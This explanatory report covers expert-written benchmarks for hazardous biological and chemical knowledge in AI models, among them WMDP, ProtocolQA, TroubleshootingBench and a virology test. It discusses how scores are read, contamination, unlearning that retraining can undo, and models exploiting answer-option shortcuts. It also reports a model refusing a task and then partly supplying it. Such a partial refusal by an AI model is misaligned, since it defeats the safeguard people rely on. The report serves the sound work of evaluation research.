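# Expert-written question sets for hazardous biological and chemical knowledge in AI models

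## What are these question sets, and why do developers use them?

Expert-written question sets are exams for AI models. Specialists write questions with agreed answers, a tester puts them to a model, and the score is the share it answers correctly. Some sets cover biology and chemistry that could help someone make a weapon. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use them to evaluate new models, as does the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced systems. Developers mostly want to learn whether a model is near a capability threshold, the level of ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards.

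Testers want to know whether a novice could get further towards a weapon with the model than without it, but nobody can run that experiment. Steph Guerra, who heads work on AI and biology at the US think tank RAND, says in The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust* (2026) that biology does not allow an end-to-end test, because no tester can let someone build a bioweapon. Even a study of whether a model helps people make an influenza virus is, in her words, "often not possible or advisable". Hacking skills are easier to test, because testers can set a model to work on a digital copy of a network. In biology and chemistry, testers instead ask the model questions and infer the danger from its answers.

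### The stages behind the questions

Evaluators divide the making of a weapon into stages and write questions for each. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a public question set whose initials stand for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, uses a chain that starts with ideation and ends with release. Ideation means forming the idea and looking into what others have done. Next comes a design, build, test and learn cycle familiar to bioengineers: the maker decides on paper what to make, makes it in the laboratory, tests whether it has the intended properties, and uses the results in the next design. A brewer developing a new yeast follows the same cycle, which is one reason so much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary laboratory knowledge. Release means using the finished agent against people.

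Other groups divide the process into different stages. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, published a taxonomy of biological safety tests that adds acquisition (getting materials and equipment) and amplification (making an attack more disruptive, for instance by manipulating people through a social engineering campaign). For chemistry, Li and colleagues list sourcing, synthesis, purification and checking, transport, and deployment.

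The question sets cover some stages of the chain better than others. Li and colleagues drew their questions about release largely from the published history of bioweapons and, to avoid spreading sensitive information, added none about releasing potential pandemic pathogens. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, most evaluations test whether a model can guide someone through designing and producing a pathogen in a laboratory, while the operational side of an attack is less well understood. A high total score is therefore better evidence of knowledge about the laboratory stages than about the stages at either end of the chain.

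### Three formats, and one blank gel

An item is one question with its answer key or marking rubric. The item's format affects the score a good deal, and a harmless example shows the differences between formats. A student runs DNA samples through a gel, a slab of jelly that sorts fragments by size, and sees no bands, even in the first lane, which holds a ready-made reference mixture called a ladder.

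As a multiple-choice item, the blank-gel question would list four possible causes, one of them correct. A computer can mark it immediately, but guessing scores 25%. A multi-select question also lists several causes, and the solver must select every correct one and no others. If one or more of four options could be correct, the chance of guessing the right combination falls to one in fifteen. A forgotten stain would explain the blank gel, and so would reversed electrodes, which drive the DNA off the wrong end. Degraded samples would not, because the ladder would still show.

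In the short-answer format, the solver gets no answer options, and an expert or a second model marks the reply against a rubric. World Class Biology, a 96-question set from the non-profit SecureBio, lists points that an answer must contain and points that it must not. For the gel question, the rubric might require the solver to state that the missing ladder shows the samples are not the problem, and fail any answer that advises the student to extract the DNA again.

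OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025), which reports the model's tests and safeguards, describes two format changes that made existing questions harder. SecureBio changed a virology set from single-answer to multi-select, and OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, a set by the research organisation FutureHouse, as short-answer questions. Scores from before and after such a change are not directly comparable.

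### Reading a score

A model's score is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same questions. The expert baseline is the score of human specialists under stated conditions. GPQA, a general science test written by PhD-level experts, is a non-hazardous example. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out in November 2023, against an expert baseline of 70%, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. A score of 92% is close to saturation, the point at which models score so high that a test no longer distinguishes between them.

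"The expert baseline" can refer to more than one score. OpenAI had 19 PhD scientists answer its version of ProtocolQA. Their median score was 42%, while their consensus score was 54%. A model that scored 48% would beat the typical expert but not the consensus, so a company could truthfully report that the model was above or below the expert baseline.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. If a teacher posts the gel question and its answer online, a later model may have memorised the answer, so a correct response would no longer show that the model can work out why a gel is blank. Public sets carry this risk from the day they are released. This is one argument for controlled-access sets, which the owners keep private and run themselves or through approved testers.

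Many of the withheld sets test tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing or from colleagues and seldom write down. For example, a protocol may say "mix gently" without specifying how gently, which people learn through practice. People can explain some of this know-how when asked, but some of it is physical skill that they can't easily put into words. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) call the second kind "somatic" and point out that multiple-choice tests generally miss it.

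### Knowing, answering and helping

Whether a model has the knowledge to answer a question, whether it will answer, and whether the answer helps a person are separate issues, but discussions of these tests often conflate them. A model may have the knowledge to explain why a student's gel is blank but refuse to answer. It may also explain the fault correctly to a student who still cannot pour a gel.

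Question sets can't measure a model's knowledge if the model refuses to answer. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers run many of these tests before they add safeguards. OpenAI also trains a "helpful-only" variant, which does not refuse, for this purpose. According to the GPT-5 card, the safeguarded model refused every prompt when SecureBio gave it a series of long-form and multi-step biology tasks, while the helpful-only variant did substantially better than experienced human testers on the multi-step tasks.

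Partial refusals make models harder to compare. In April 2026, SecureBio assessed a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and compared its results with those of older models, including Anthropic's Opus 4. Opus 4 had refused over 90% of the items in a set about human pathogens, yet it scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. It would rank near the bottom if refusals counted as wrong, but near the top if they were left out. Neither ranking is quite fair, since the items a model agrees to answer may not be typical of the rest.

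Refusal tests measure only whether a model is willing to answer. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) has 542 prompts, of which its writers judged that a model should refuse 398 from general users and answer the other 144. A perfect score means that the model's choices match the writers' judgments. BioTIER does not test whether the model could have answered the 398 well. Refusals can also be incomplete. SecureBio saw the GPT-5.5 version decline some tasks and then supply part of the solution.

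Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the gain beyond what conventional tools already allow, so the comparison group can use a search engine. Suppose 20 beginners try to grow a yeast culture with web search and 9 succeed, while 12 of another 20 succeed with web search and a model. The uplift is 15 percentage points, regardless of the model's score on any exam. In biosecurity, such trials use harmless stand-in tasks, sometimes in a wet lab, where people physically handle biological or chemical materials.

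Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, whereas a model with a high score may still be unable to put its knowledge together in the right order. Ho and Berg interpret the scores the same way. On this reading, a question set is a rule-out test, because a low score is evidence of safety but a high score doesn't show whether the model's knowledge would provide uplift. Even a low score is evidence of safety only if the testers tried hard to draw out what the model knows. OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound because better prompting or further training might bring out more.

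### Why not simply run human trials?

Developers do run some uplift studies, but Marshall and colleagues describe them as expensive, slow and ethically constrained, and conclude that they cannot replace tests of the model itself. A laboratory trial with dozens of novices would take longer than a week, while question sets can be run within one. SecureBio had access to the pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and in that time it tested one of them on four question sets, running each around ten times or more.

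Most of the cost of a question set comes from writing it. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on 4,157 questions, or roughly $48 each, and a little over half of the questions were about cybersecurity. Running the finished set costs little, and anyone who has the questions can repeat the test on later models. Ho and Berg consider automatically marked questions the only kind of biological evaluation suited to numerical comparison across laboratories and over time. By their count, such questions made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's in mid-2025. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests, starting with chemical and biological question sets.

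### The main sets

Six sets come up again and again in developers' reports and in the research on them.

| Set | Size | Format | Authors | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 1,520 items in Li and colleagues; 1,273 in Ho and Berg | Multiple-choice, four options | Academics and technical consultants | Public |
| WMDP-Chem | 412 items in Li and colleagues; 408 in Ho and Berg | Multiple-choice, four options | Academics and technical consultants | Public |
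| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 108 items | Short answer | FutureHouse; OpenAI adapted the items | Original publicly described, based on published protocols |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 items (52 protocols, three questions each) | Short answer | PhD scientists, for OpenAI | OpenAI runs it; protocols not online |
| Gryphon Scientific tacit-knowledge set | No count in the GPT-5 card | Multiple-choice | OpenAI with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy | Unpublished |
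| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 items | Multi-select, many with images | SecureBio, with the Center for AI Safety | Controlled access |

The size of a question set can change between versions. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card lists 350 questions for the virology set, while SecureBio later gave a figure of 322. The public WMDP sets are proxy benchmarks, which can be published because they stand in for knowledge too dangerous to test openly. Their questions cover precursor knowledge, meaning knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to or forms part of the hazardous kind. Withheld sets may also exclude overtly hazardous material. SecureBio says its virology test does so and concentrates on laboratory methods that can be used for both medicine and misuse.

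### From red teams to withheld exams

Early testing relied on people talking with a model. In a red-team exercise, specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. The Frontier Model Forum's list of public biological evaluations includes two of these exercises for 2023: OpenAI's work on GPT-4 and a study by Gopal and colleagues on the effects of releasing the weights of future models. In early 2024, RAND and OpenAI each reported studies that compared people working with a model to people without one.

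Li and colleagues objected that developers' tests at the time were private, manual and highly specific. Outside researchers could not use them to develop countermeasures, and because each test covered only a few routes to a weapon, a model's poor performance gave limited reassurance. In response, they released the public proxy in March 2024. Private question sets also appeared around the same time. In May 2024 UK AISI reported that several models had answered more than 600 unpublished expert-written questions in chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training.

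By June 2025, Ho and Berg judged the public sets WMDP and FutureHouse's wider collection (which includes ProtocolQA) already largely saturated. They named the Virology Capabilities Test as the exception among the most common sets. SecureBio had completed that test earlier in the year with support from the AI Safety Fund. The fund also backed new benchmarks on bacterial threats, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. TroubleshootingBench, which appeared in the GPT-5 system card in August 2025, was built from procedures that scientists had used in the lab but never put online.

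The harder sets have remained useful somewhat longer. The GPT-5.5 version that SecureBio tested in April 2026 scored 52% on the virology test, which left room for improvement but was higher than the score of any expert who had taken it. Two months later, the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), for a model OpenAI built for life-science research, still relied on ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench, the Gryphon set and SecureBio's virology questions.

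## How can a public test measure hazardous knowledge without publishing it?

Nobody should publish the questions that would best reveal whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and publishing the answers would be worse. Li and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by limiting WMDP to precursor knowledge. Researchers now use the set widely, but the evidence that it is a good proxy for hazardous knowledge is weaker than its wide use suggests. The only direct test is a small experiment by Li and colleagues themselves.

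### Green, yellow and red

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three hazard levels. Green is general science, such as the fact that mitochondria supply a cell with energy. Red is knowledge that directly helps someone make or use a weapon, such as working instructions. Yellow lies between the two and includes expert-level virology and specialised laboratory techniques. Every WMDP item is supposed to fall in the yellow level.

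A model's score on yellow items is meant to indicate how much red knowledge it has. The set is also meant to test unlearning methods, which remove knowledge from a trained model. The writers mainly chose knowledge useful for attack, because unlearning biosafety procedures would make a model less useful to people with good intentions.

Yellow knowledge can be a precursor, a neighbour or a component of red knowledge. Suppose a brewery has a secret method for making a prize yeast strain and wants to know whether a model has learned it. The brewery can't put the method in a public exam, but it could ask how to insert a new gene into yeast. That is a precursor, because anyone using the secret method must be able to do it first. It could ask how other brewers made similar strains by public methods, which is a neighbour. Or it could ask how to measure a culture's alcohol tolerance, which is a component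 because it is an ordinary step in the secret method. None of these questions reveals the method, but a model that fails them all probably doesn't know it.

WMDP tests knowledge related to hazardous knowledge, and the relation differs by field. In biology, Li and colleagues treat published research on enhanced pathogens as a precursor to developing new ones. Chemistry topics such as synthesis include questions that vary widely in hazard, so the question writers collected questions that come close to the hazardous ones. In cybersecurity, an attack tool has several parts, and the questions cover each part separately.

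The features that make a yellow item a good proxy also make it riskier to publish. A question about basic cell biology is safe to print but is a poor measure of weapons knowledge. A question just short of the red boundary is a much better measure, but reviewers have more reason to remove it.

### From threat model to published item

Li and colleagues started with threat models, which describe how an attacker might proceed and what the attacker would need to know. For biology, they considered how AI could increase the danger by giving more people access to existing threats and by opening up new areas of biology. They concentrated on agents that spread from person to person but included some questions on agents that do not.

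The team also asked outside biosecurity experts which topics a public set could cover. The topics had to illustrate what a model should not disclose, while adding little risk by appearing in the set. For the stage of making an agent in a laboratory, the team says the knowledge is mainly what a low-skilled person could already find through routine online sources. That makes the items safer to publish, but it also limits what a correct answer can show about uplift, because the comparison group in an uplift study can search the web too.

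Li and colleagues give three reasons to test knowledge even if an attacker's main obstacle is obtaining materials and equipment. Laboratory automation, outsourcing and community laboratories may make that obstacle smaller in future. Some knowledge helps a person get past it. Knowledge of more dangerous agents also raises the expected damage, even if the obstacle remains. These are reasonable grounds, although the first is a forecast and none of them makes a test score an estimate of risk.

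Academics and technical consultants then wrote the questions, basing them on what an adversary might need to learn along the way. According to Li and colleagues' announcement, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, had brought together more than twenty academic institutions, consultancies and industry partners for its project with the data company Scale AI. The writers drew many of the biology questions from open-access papers. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality.

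In a separate review, domain experts flagged questions they considered sensitive, and the team immediately excluded them. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two additional experts judged every item in these fields. Finally, outside lawyers helped the team check the set against US export-control rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations.

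In the first round, each expert flagged questions based on their own view of the risks, so a different panel could well have drawn the line elsewhere. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the benchmark as a whole might "inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use", because even a set of harmless questions can reveal which topics worry specialists. They offer the sensitivity review as their response to this risk.

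### Why the set has two sizes

The first release of WMDP had 4,157 items, and the version that Li and colleagues presented in July 2024 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, had 3,668. In this table, the later version's cybersecurity count was calculated by subtracting the counts for the other two fields from the total.

| Field | First release | ICML version | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | 1,273 | 247 |
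| Chemistry | 412 | 408 | 4 |
| Cybersecurity | 2,225 | 1,987 | 238 |
| Total | 4,157 | 3,668 | 489 |

The project's notes explain most of the difference. In an update dated 23 April 2024, copied on the research software index Ecosyste.ms, the team said it had removed some cybersecurity questions because they were too long to run easily. It had removed some biology questions for "insufficient dual-use potential", and it thanked people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI for pointing this out. The team also reported formatting and character-encoding faults, which may account for the four chemistry items.

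About one in six biology questions was removed because it tested harmless or nearly harmless knowledge. A model could answer these questions correctly without knowing anything of concern. The sensitivity review had not caught them because it was looking for questions that were too dangerous to publish. Readers outside the project noticed the mistake within weeks because they could see the questions.

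The development cost comes to about $55 per question in the smaller set. That set is now the usual one, and it is the version used in *WMDP* from Inspect Evals, a library of ready-to-run model tests that the UK government hosts. Scores from the first release, including those in the paper's main experiment, are based on a somewhat different set of questions.

### Testing the proxy on 122 withheld items

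In the sensitivity review, Li and colleagues judged 122 biology questions too sensitive to release. They kept these as a private set and used it to test the proxy argument. If yellow knowledge is a good proxy for red knowledge, a model should do about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, and removing the knowledge that the public questions test should also remove the knowledge that the private ones test.

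Li and colleagues tested two openly available models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, which scored 65.5% and 76.3% on the public biology questions. They then applied their unlearning method, which used biology papers rather than the test questions. The scores fell to 29.3% and 30.9%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Both before and after unlearning, each model's accuracy was similar on the private and public sets. They concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge. The revised version of their paper reports the comparison between the two sets only for Zephyr-7B.

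The result is some evidence that the public set is a fair proxy, because a model could have answered the public questions well and failed the sensitive ones. The public set would then have overstated the model's hazardous knowledge. The scores after removal are a further check, since scores on both sets moved together when the team changed what the models knew.

Two models are too few to show whether public scores predict private ones. A tester would want to compare many models, from weak to strong, and check whether those that do better on one set also do better on the other. Neither of the two models was among the strongest of its time, since GPT-4 scored 81.6% on the same public items, so the experiment doesn't show whether public scores predict private ones near the top of the scale, where developers most need to know.

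The private set is also small. If a model's true accuracy is 65%, chance can move its score on 122 questions by about eight points in either direction, so there could be a real difference of that size despite the reported "similar accuracy."

A deeper problem is that the two sets are so similar. The 122 items came from the same project as the other set and have the same four-option format. Reviewers separated them by sensitivity, not difficulty, and a sensitive fact may be easier to recall than a harmless one. Some of the agreement between the sets may therefore come from how the questions were written. The comparison also does not show that a model which recognises a sensitive fact among four options could supply it unprompted or use it in a plan.

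The removal method damaged the models' general grasp of virology, including parts that any student learns, which could also explain their scores after removal. Li and colleagues ran the models on a general exam called MMLU. Zephyr-7B's score on college biology barely changed, but its score on introductory virology fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly below chance. Yi-34B's virology score fell from 56.6% to 27.7%. Such damage would probably have made private questions about viruses harder even if the public items were a poor guide to sensitive knowledge. The scores after removal therefore show that the public and private sets cover related subjects, but not that a score on one predicts a score on the other.

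### Why a low score says more than a high one

The blank gel shows why Li and colleagues trust a low score more than a high one. DNA carries a negative charge, so it moves towards the positive electrode. A model that doesn't know this is unlikely to work out that a student connected the electrodes the wrong way round, but knowing it may not be enough, because the model may still not think of the electrodes or see how the fact explains the blank gel.

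This argument depends on a low score reflecting a real lack of knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford examined this with models trained from scratch. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had filtered documents related to hazardous biology. The filtered models scored lower on WMDP-Bio, but the filter may also have removed multiple-choice exercises, giving those models less practice with the format. To check, the researchers gave a filtered and an unfiltered model further training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Each gained only about two percentage points on a cleaned-up version of WMDP-Bio, and the gap between them remained, which made a lack of knowledge the likelier explanation.

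A model that fails WMDP on its own may do much better with a search tool. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on 1,000 biology questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written from the abstracts of scientific papers. The models answered well when they were also given the relevant abstract, even though they had not learned the material in training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a search tool could use it without the model, so the uplift in that case is likely to be limited. That seems right for a fact in a single abstract, but it is less clear for a task that requires finding and combining material from dozens of papers, which the experiment did not cover.

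Low scores may not last, either. After Li and colleagues removed cybersecurity knowledge from a model, further training on relevant text brought its score back up. O'Brien and colleagues found that knowledge was harder to restore in their filtered models, which withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on biology papers. This difference matters for models that anyone can download and modify, because if the developer has only suppressed the knowledge, a low score at release is weak evidence of what the model can do after someone retrains it.

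Li and colleagues say that a model can get a high score by memorising facts, and that their biology questions may be especially prone to this because so many come from papers likely to be in the training data. They suggest following a high score with fuller tests, such as red-teaming by biosecurity experts. This is a sensible use of a rule-out test, but it stops helping to select models for further testing once every strong model scores high. GPT-4 scored 81.6% when the benchmark was released, which left little room for higher scores, and Ho and Berg reported only fifteen months later that the benchmark was nearly saturated.

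### A science quiz?

Saturation would matter less if the items resembled the work of making a weapon, but Ho and Berg think they often don't. They find that many WMDP items read like science quiz questions and that the set tests hazardous knowledge in a "textbook-like fashion". They suggest this is because WMDP was designed to help researchers develop unlearning methods and was not optimised for practical laboratory knowledge.

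In the gel example, a quiz question would ask which electrode DNA moves towards, while a laboratory question would describe the empty gel and ask what went wrong. Both concern the same fact, but only the laboratory question requires realising that the fact is relevant. A model could answer thousands of quiz questions correctly without showing much skill at laboratory questions.

Li and colleagues say that the biology questions mainly test knowledge but include some kinds of tacit knowledge, such as what a person needs to troubleshoot an experiment. This only partly answers Ho and Berg, who object to the balance of the set, because a minority of practical items would not change that balance. O'Brien and colleagues, who rely on WMDP-Bio for their main results, concede most of Ho and Berg's point. They describe it as a test of factual knowledge and say that real capability may require other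 skills, such as interpreting images and using tools. They defend the format as a standard test that takes little compute and works on models that have had no training as chatbots.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* answers a broader version of the criticism, which is that benchmarks miss the real bottlenecks and only wet-lab uplift studies can settle the matter. The post accepts that uplift studies would be the strongest evidence, but argues that model tests have an important role in a hierarchy that starts with theoretical arguments. SecureBio has an interest in the answer, since it builds such tests and several of its staff helped write WMDP. The reply is still fair, because weak evidence is worth having when the alternative is an argument with no data. But it doesn't show that any particular question is useful, and a quiz question remains weak evidence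 about laboratory work.

### Answering without the question

Models can often pick the right answer in WMDP-Bio without seeing the question, which is the more damaging finding for the benchmark. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, nearly twice the rate of random guessing. When they showed models only the four options for each item, Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%.

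Memorisation is not a good explanation for this. Llama 3.3 did best of the three, and its training data reportedly ended in December 2023, three months before the WMDP questions came out.

All three models answered the same 405 items (32% of the set) correctly from the answer options alone. If their successes had been unrelated, they would have overlapped on only about 180 items, so the models were evidently responding to the same features. O'Brien and colleagues classed the 405 items as open to shortcuts and removed them, leaving 868 in a version they call WMDP-Bio Robust.

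A solver might be shown four answer options about gels without the question: "DNA melts the gel"; "DNA dissolves the stain"; "DNA carries a negative charge, so it moves towards the positive electrode"; "DNA has no charge". A solver who knows no biology might choose the third because it is the longest and most detailed. Question writers easily produce this pattern, since correct statements often need qualifications that wrong ones don't. But a solver who knows about DNA would also choose the third, because it is the only true statement. Success without the question can therefore come from a test-taking trick or from real knowledge.

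O'Brien and colleagues' scores for their own models suggest that both contribute. Their strong filter removed every training document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. The weak filter restored some of those documents in the final phase of training, after a second program classified them as harmless.

| Training text | All 1,273 items | 405 shortcut items | 868 remaining items |
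|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The filtered models still got about half of the shortcut items right, although they had seen far less of the relevant biology. This is expected if the options gave the answers away. But filtering also lowered scores on these items by 17 to 24 points, compared with about nine points on the rest, which suggests that the shortcut items test some knowledge of biology as well as test-taking skill. Discarding all 405 therefore probably removes some useful questions.

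The researchers also tried a "cloze" format, in which the model never sees the four answers together and so can't compare them for clues. The tester attaches one answer at a time to the question and records the probability that the model assigns to the answer's wording. Long answers tend to have lower probabilities because they contain more words, so the tester divides the logarithm of each probability by the answer's length. The tester treats the answer with the highest result as the model's choice. This works for 1,076 of the 1,273 items. The other 197 make sense only if the solver can compare the options, as with "all of the above".

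The filtered models scored nine or ten points above chance on the 868 multiple-choice items, but only at about chance on the cloze items. A researcher would therefore conclude from the multiple-choice scores that the models had kept a little hazardous knowledge, and from the cloze scores that they had kept almost none.

A failed experiment in the same study gives further reason for caution. O'Brien and colleagues tried to make their models less knowledgeable by training them on biology documents that Claude had rewritten to contain false information, but scores on the proxy tests often rose. False documents should not teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the biology-related text helped the models exploit patterns in the answer options.

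Shortcuts raise scores, so they are more likely to make a model without hazardous knowledge appear to have it than the reverse. For a rule-out test, that is the safer error. It is a serious problem for anyone comparing two models or checking whether a safeguard worked, because a ten-point difference could come from knowledge or from skill at choosing between options. A model with no knowledge of biology could reach 46% using answer length alone, so a score of 50% is much less impressive than it seems when compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

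The longest-answer result also affects how to read the private-set experiment. After the removal of hazardous knowledge, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B scored around 30% on the public items, well below what a solver could get by picking the longest option. Models that had lost only the relevant facts should still have been able to use such cues. The removal seems to have disrupted how they handled questions on these topics altogether, which would lower scores on the private items too, whether or not the public set is a good proxy. A cleaner test would be to run the 122 items in the cloze format on models whose training text had been filtered from the start.

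## How do wet-lab troubleshooting questions test knowledge that is not written down?

A troubleshooting question describes a failed experiment and asks for the cause or the remedy, so it is closer to laboratory work than the quiz questions in WMDP. OpenAI relies heavily on troubleshooting questions because it hypothesizes that wet-lab skill, "especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting", is one of the main obstacles for a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

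Tacit knowledge is hard to test with written questions because they can cover only what someone can put into words. Question writers have tried several ways to include more of this knowledge.

PCR, a routine method for copying a chosen stretch of DNA, can show how the designs differ. A student mixes a DNA sample with a copying enzyme and primers, short pieces of DNA that mark where copying starts. A machine then heats and cools the tube about thirty times. In each round, high heat separates the two DNA strands, a lower temperature lets the primers attach, and a temperature in between lets the enzyme copy. When the student runs the result on a gel, the ladder shows up clearly, but the lane with her PCR is empty.

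### Planted errors and answer options

FutureHouse published LAB-Bench, a collection of practical biology tasks for AI models, in 2024. Its ProtocolQA section covers protocols, the written instructions for an experiment. The question writers took published protocols, planted an error in each, described what happened in the laboratory as a result, and asked how to fix the procedure. The model chose from a list of answers. Laurent, Bou and colleagues explain in *LABBench2* (2026), a paper on LAB-Bench's successor, that the answer options were a concession that made marking easier.

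For the PCR example, a ProtocolQA-style item would print the whole protocol with one line altered, so that the step where primers attach runs at 80 °C instead of 58 °C. Ordinary primers do not bind to the DNA at 80 °C, so the enzyme has nowhere to start copying. The options might be to lower that temperature to 58 °C, halve the sample DNA, run the gel for longer, or shorten the copying step.

The correct option identifies the error, so someone who never noticed the 80 °C in the protocol can still answer correctly by working out which of the four options could explain an empty lane. The ladder has separated properly, so the gel is not the problem, and less DNA or less copying time would hardly help.

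### Taking the options away

OpenAI turned 108 of these items into short-answer questions without changing the protocols or the planted errors. In the PCR example, the solver would get only the protocol and the empty lane, and would have to read every step, think of what could cause an empty lane (such as a forgotten enzyme, the wrong primers or spoiled DNA), and notice that one temperature is wrong.

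Short-answer questions are harder than multiple-choice ones partly because lucky guesses are less likely. A solver who knows 40% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest will score about 55%, because about a quarter of the guesses will be right. The same solver would score about 40% on short-answer questions. The drop can be larger, because options also remind solvers of things they would not otherwise have recalled.

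The scores suggest that the answer options made the questions much easier. The multiple-choice version was very difficult for models when it came out, according to Laurent and colleagues, but it was close to saturation by 2025. OpenAI's strongest models of 2026 still score around 40% on the short-answer version. The comparison isn't exact, because the short-answer version uses only 108 of the original questions and marking it requires judgement.

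Short answers are hard to mark when a model lists several possible faults. Asked about the empty lane, it may give six, including the temperature. Accepting the list rewards hedging, but insisting on a single answer may mean failing a reply that a supervisor would find useful. Laurent and colleagues found that models tend to suggest several changes by default, so their newer protocol questions ask for a single important error.

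### Protocols that are not online

Both versions of ProtocolQA use well-known published procedures, which are very likely in models' training data. To avoid this, OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench by recruiting scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering and asking them to write protocols they had personally used in the laboratory, with precise steps, equipment and reagents. Anyone who had adapted a protocol from a publication had to change at least several steps significantly.

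The scientists then wrote three troubleshooting questions for each protocol. Each question introduces a subtle or realistic mistake in carrying out the procedure and describes the failure that follows. OpenAI gives the example of improper homogenisation, which means failing to break up and blend a sample properly. Independent experts reviewed the material, and the finished set has 156 short-answer questions covering 52 protocols.

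A PCR question of this kind might describe a student who thaws her reagents, as her laboratory's protocol instructs. She draws magnesium solution, which the enzyme needs, from the top of the tube without mixing it. Freezing and thawing can leave the solution weaker at the top, so she adds too little magnesium and the gel lane is empty. The protocol contains no mistake, so the solver has to connect the empty lane with a passing remark about how she handled the tube, which is the kind of connection a colleague in the lab would mention.

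TroubleshootingBench and ProtocolQA take their protocols from different sources and also test different kinds of mistake. In ProtocolQA the written instructions are wrong, while in TroubleshootingBench someone has carried them out incorrectly. A model that has memorised thousands of protocols can spot an odd temperature by comparing it with the usual one, but that comparison doesn't help it work out that someone failed to mix a tube.

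The rule about altering published protocols protects against contamination, but if a writer changed some steps only for the test, nobody may ever have run the exact procedure in the question. The failure described in the question would then be based on the writer's judgement of what would go wrong. The questions also come in groups of three about the same protocol, so a model that misunderstands one protocol can lose three marks at once, and the 156 questions provide less information than 156 unrelated ones would.

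### Knowing the people, or having tried it

OpenAI built another, unpublished set with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Its 60 multiple-choice questions have four options each and cover five stages of making a biological threat. OpenAI describes two types of question.

Tacit-knowledge items ask for facts that are obscure to anyone outside the field. To find the answer, a person would have to track down the researchers who wrote the relevant papers or know people who work on the subject. As a harmless example, suppose the standard paper on a moss gene printed one primer with a wrong letter, and its authors tell anyone who writes to them but never published a correction. The item would ask which of four primer pairs works.

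Troubleshooting questions test knowledge that people gain only by trying the protocol themselves. In the PCR example, if the DNA came from a leaf, someone used to working with leaves would know to try diluting the sample when a lane is empty. Leaf extracts often carry substances that block the enzyme, and dilution weakens their effect while leaving enough DNA to copy. If the options included both diluting the DNA and adding more, a beginner would probably choose to add more.

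The set uses the easier multiple-choice format, so its difficulty comes from how obscure the knowledge is. This makes high scores hard to interpret. OpenAI calls the set uncontaminated because nobody has published the questions, but someone may still have published the knowledge they test. A thesis or web forum may mention the diluted leaf sample, for example, and a model could also work it out from general chemistry. The options may also give some answers away, as they did in WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues' check for this, in which a model sees only the options, would take little work to run on 60 questions.

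### Scores and expert baselines

OpenAI published scores on all three sets in several system cards in 2026. The table's figures for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 come from the June card for the life-science model. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, and the table gives the best result among them on each set.

| Model or baseline | ProtocolQA, short-answer | TroubleshootingBench | Gryphon set |
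|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 37.3% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 36.7% | 49.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | 36.4% | 53.3% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 43.5% | 48.0% | 84.1%, refusals counted as correct |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 41.4% | 48.4% | 63.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as correct | 45.4% | 63.5% | 90.0% |
| Expert baseline | 54% | 36.4% | 80% |

The expert baselines are calculated differently. On TroubleshootingBench, 36.4% is the 80th percentile among 12 PhD scientists, so only two or three of them did better. On the Gryphon set, 80% is a consensus score, which counts the experts' most common answer to each question as the group's answer. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI called 54% the consensus baseline in April, but from July called it the 80th percentile of the 19 scientists. Both descriptions could be correct if the two scores happened to be the same.

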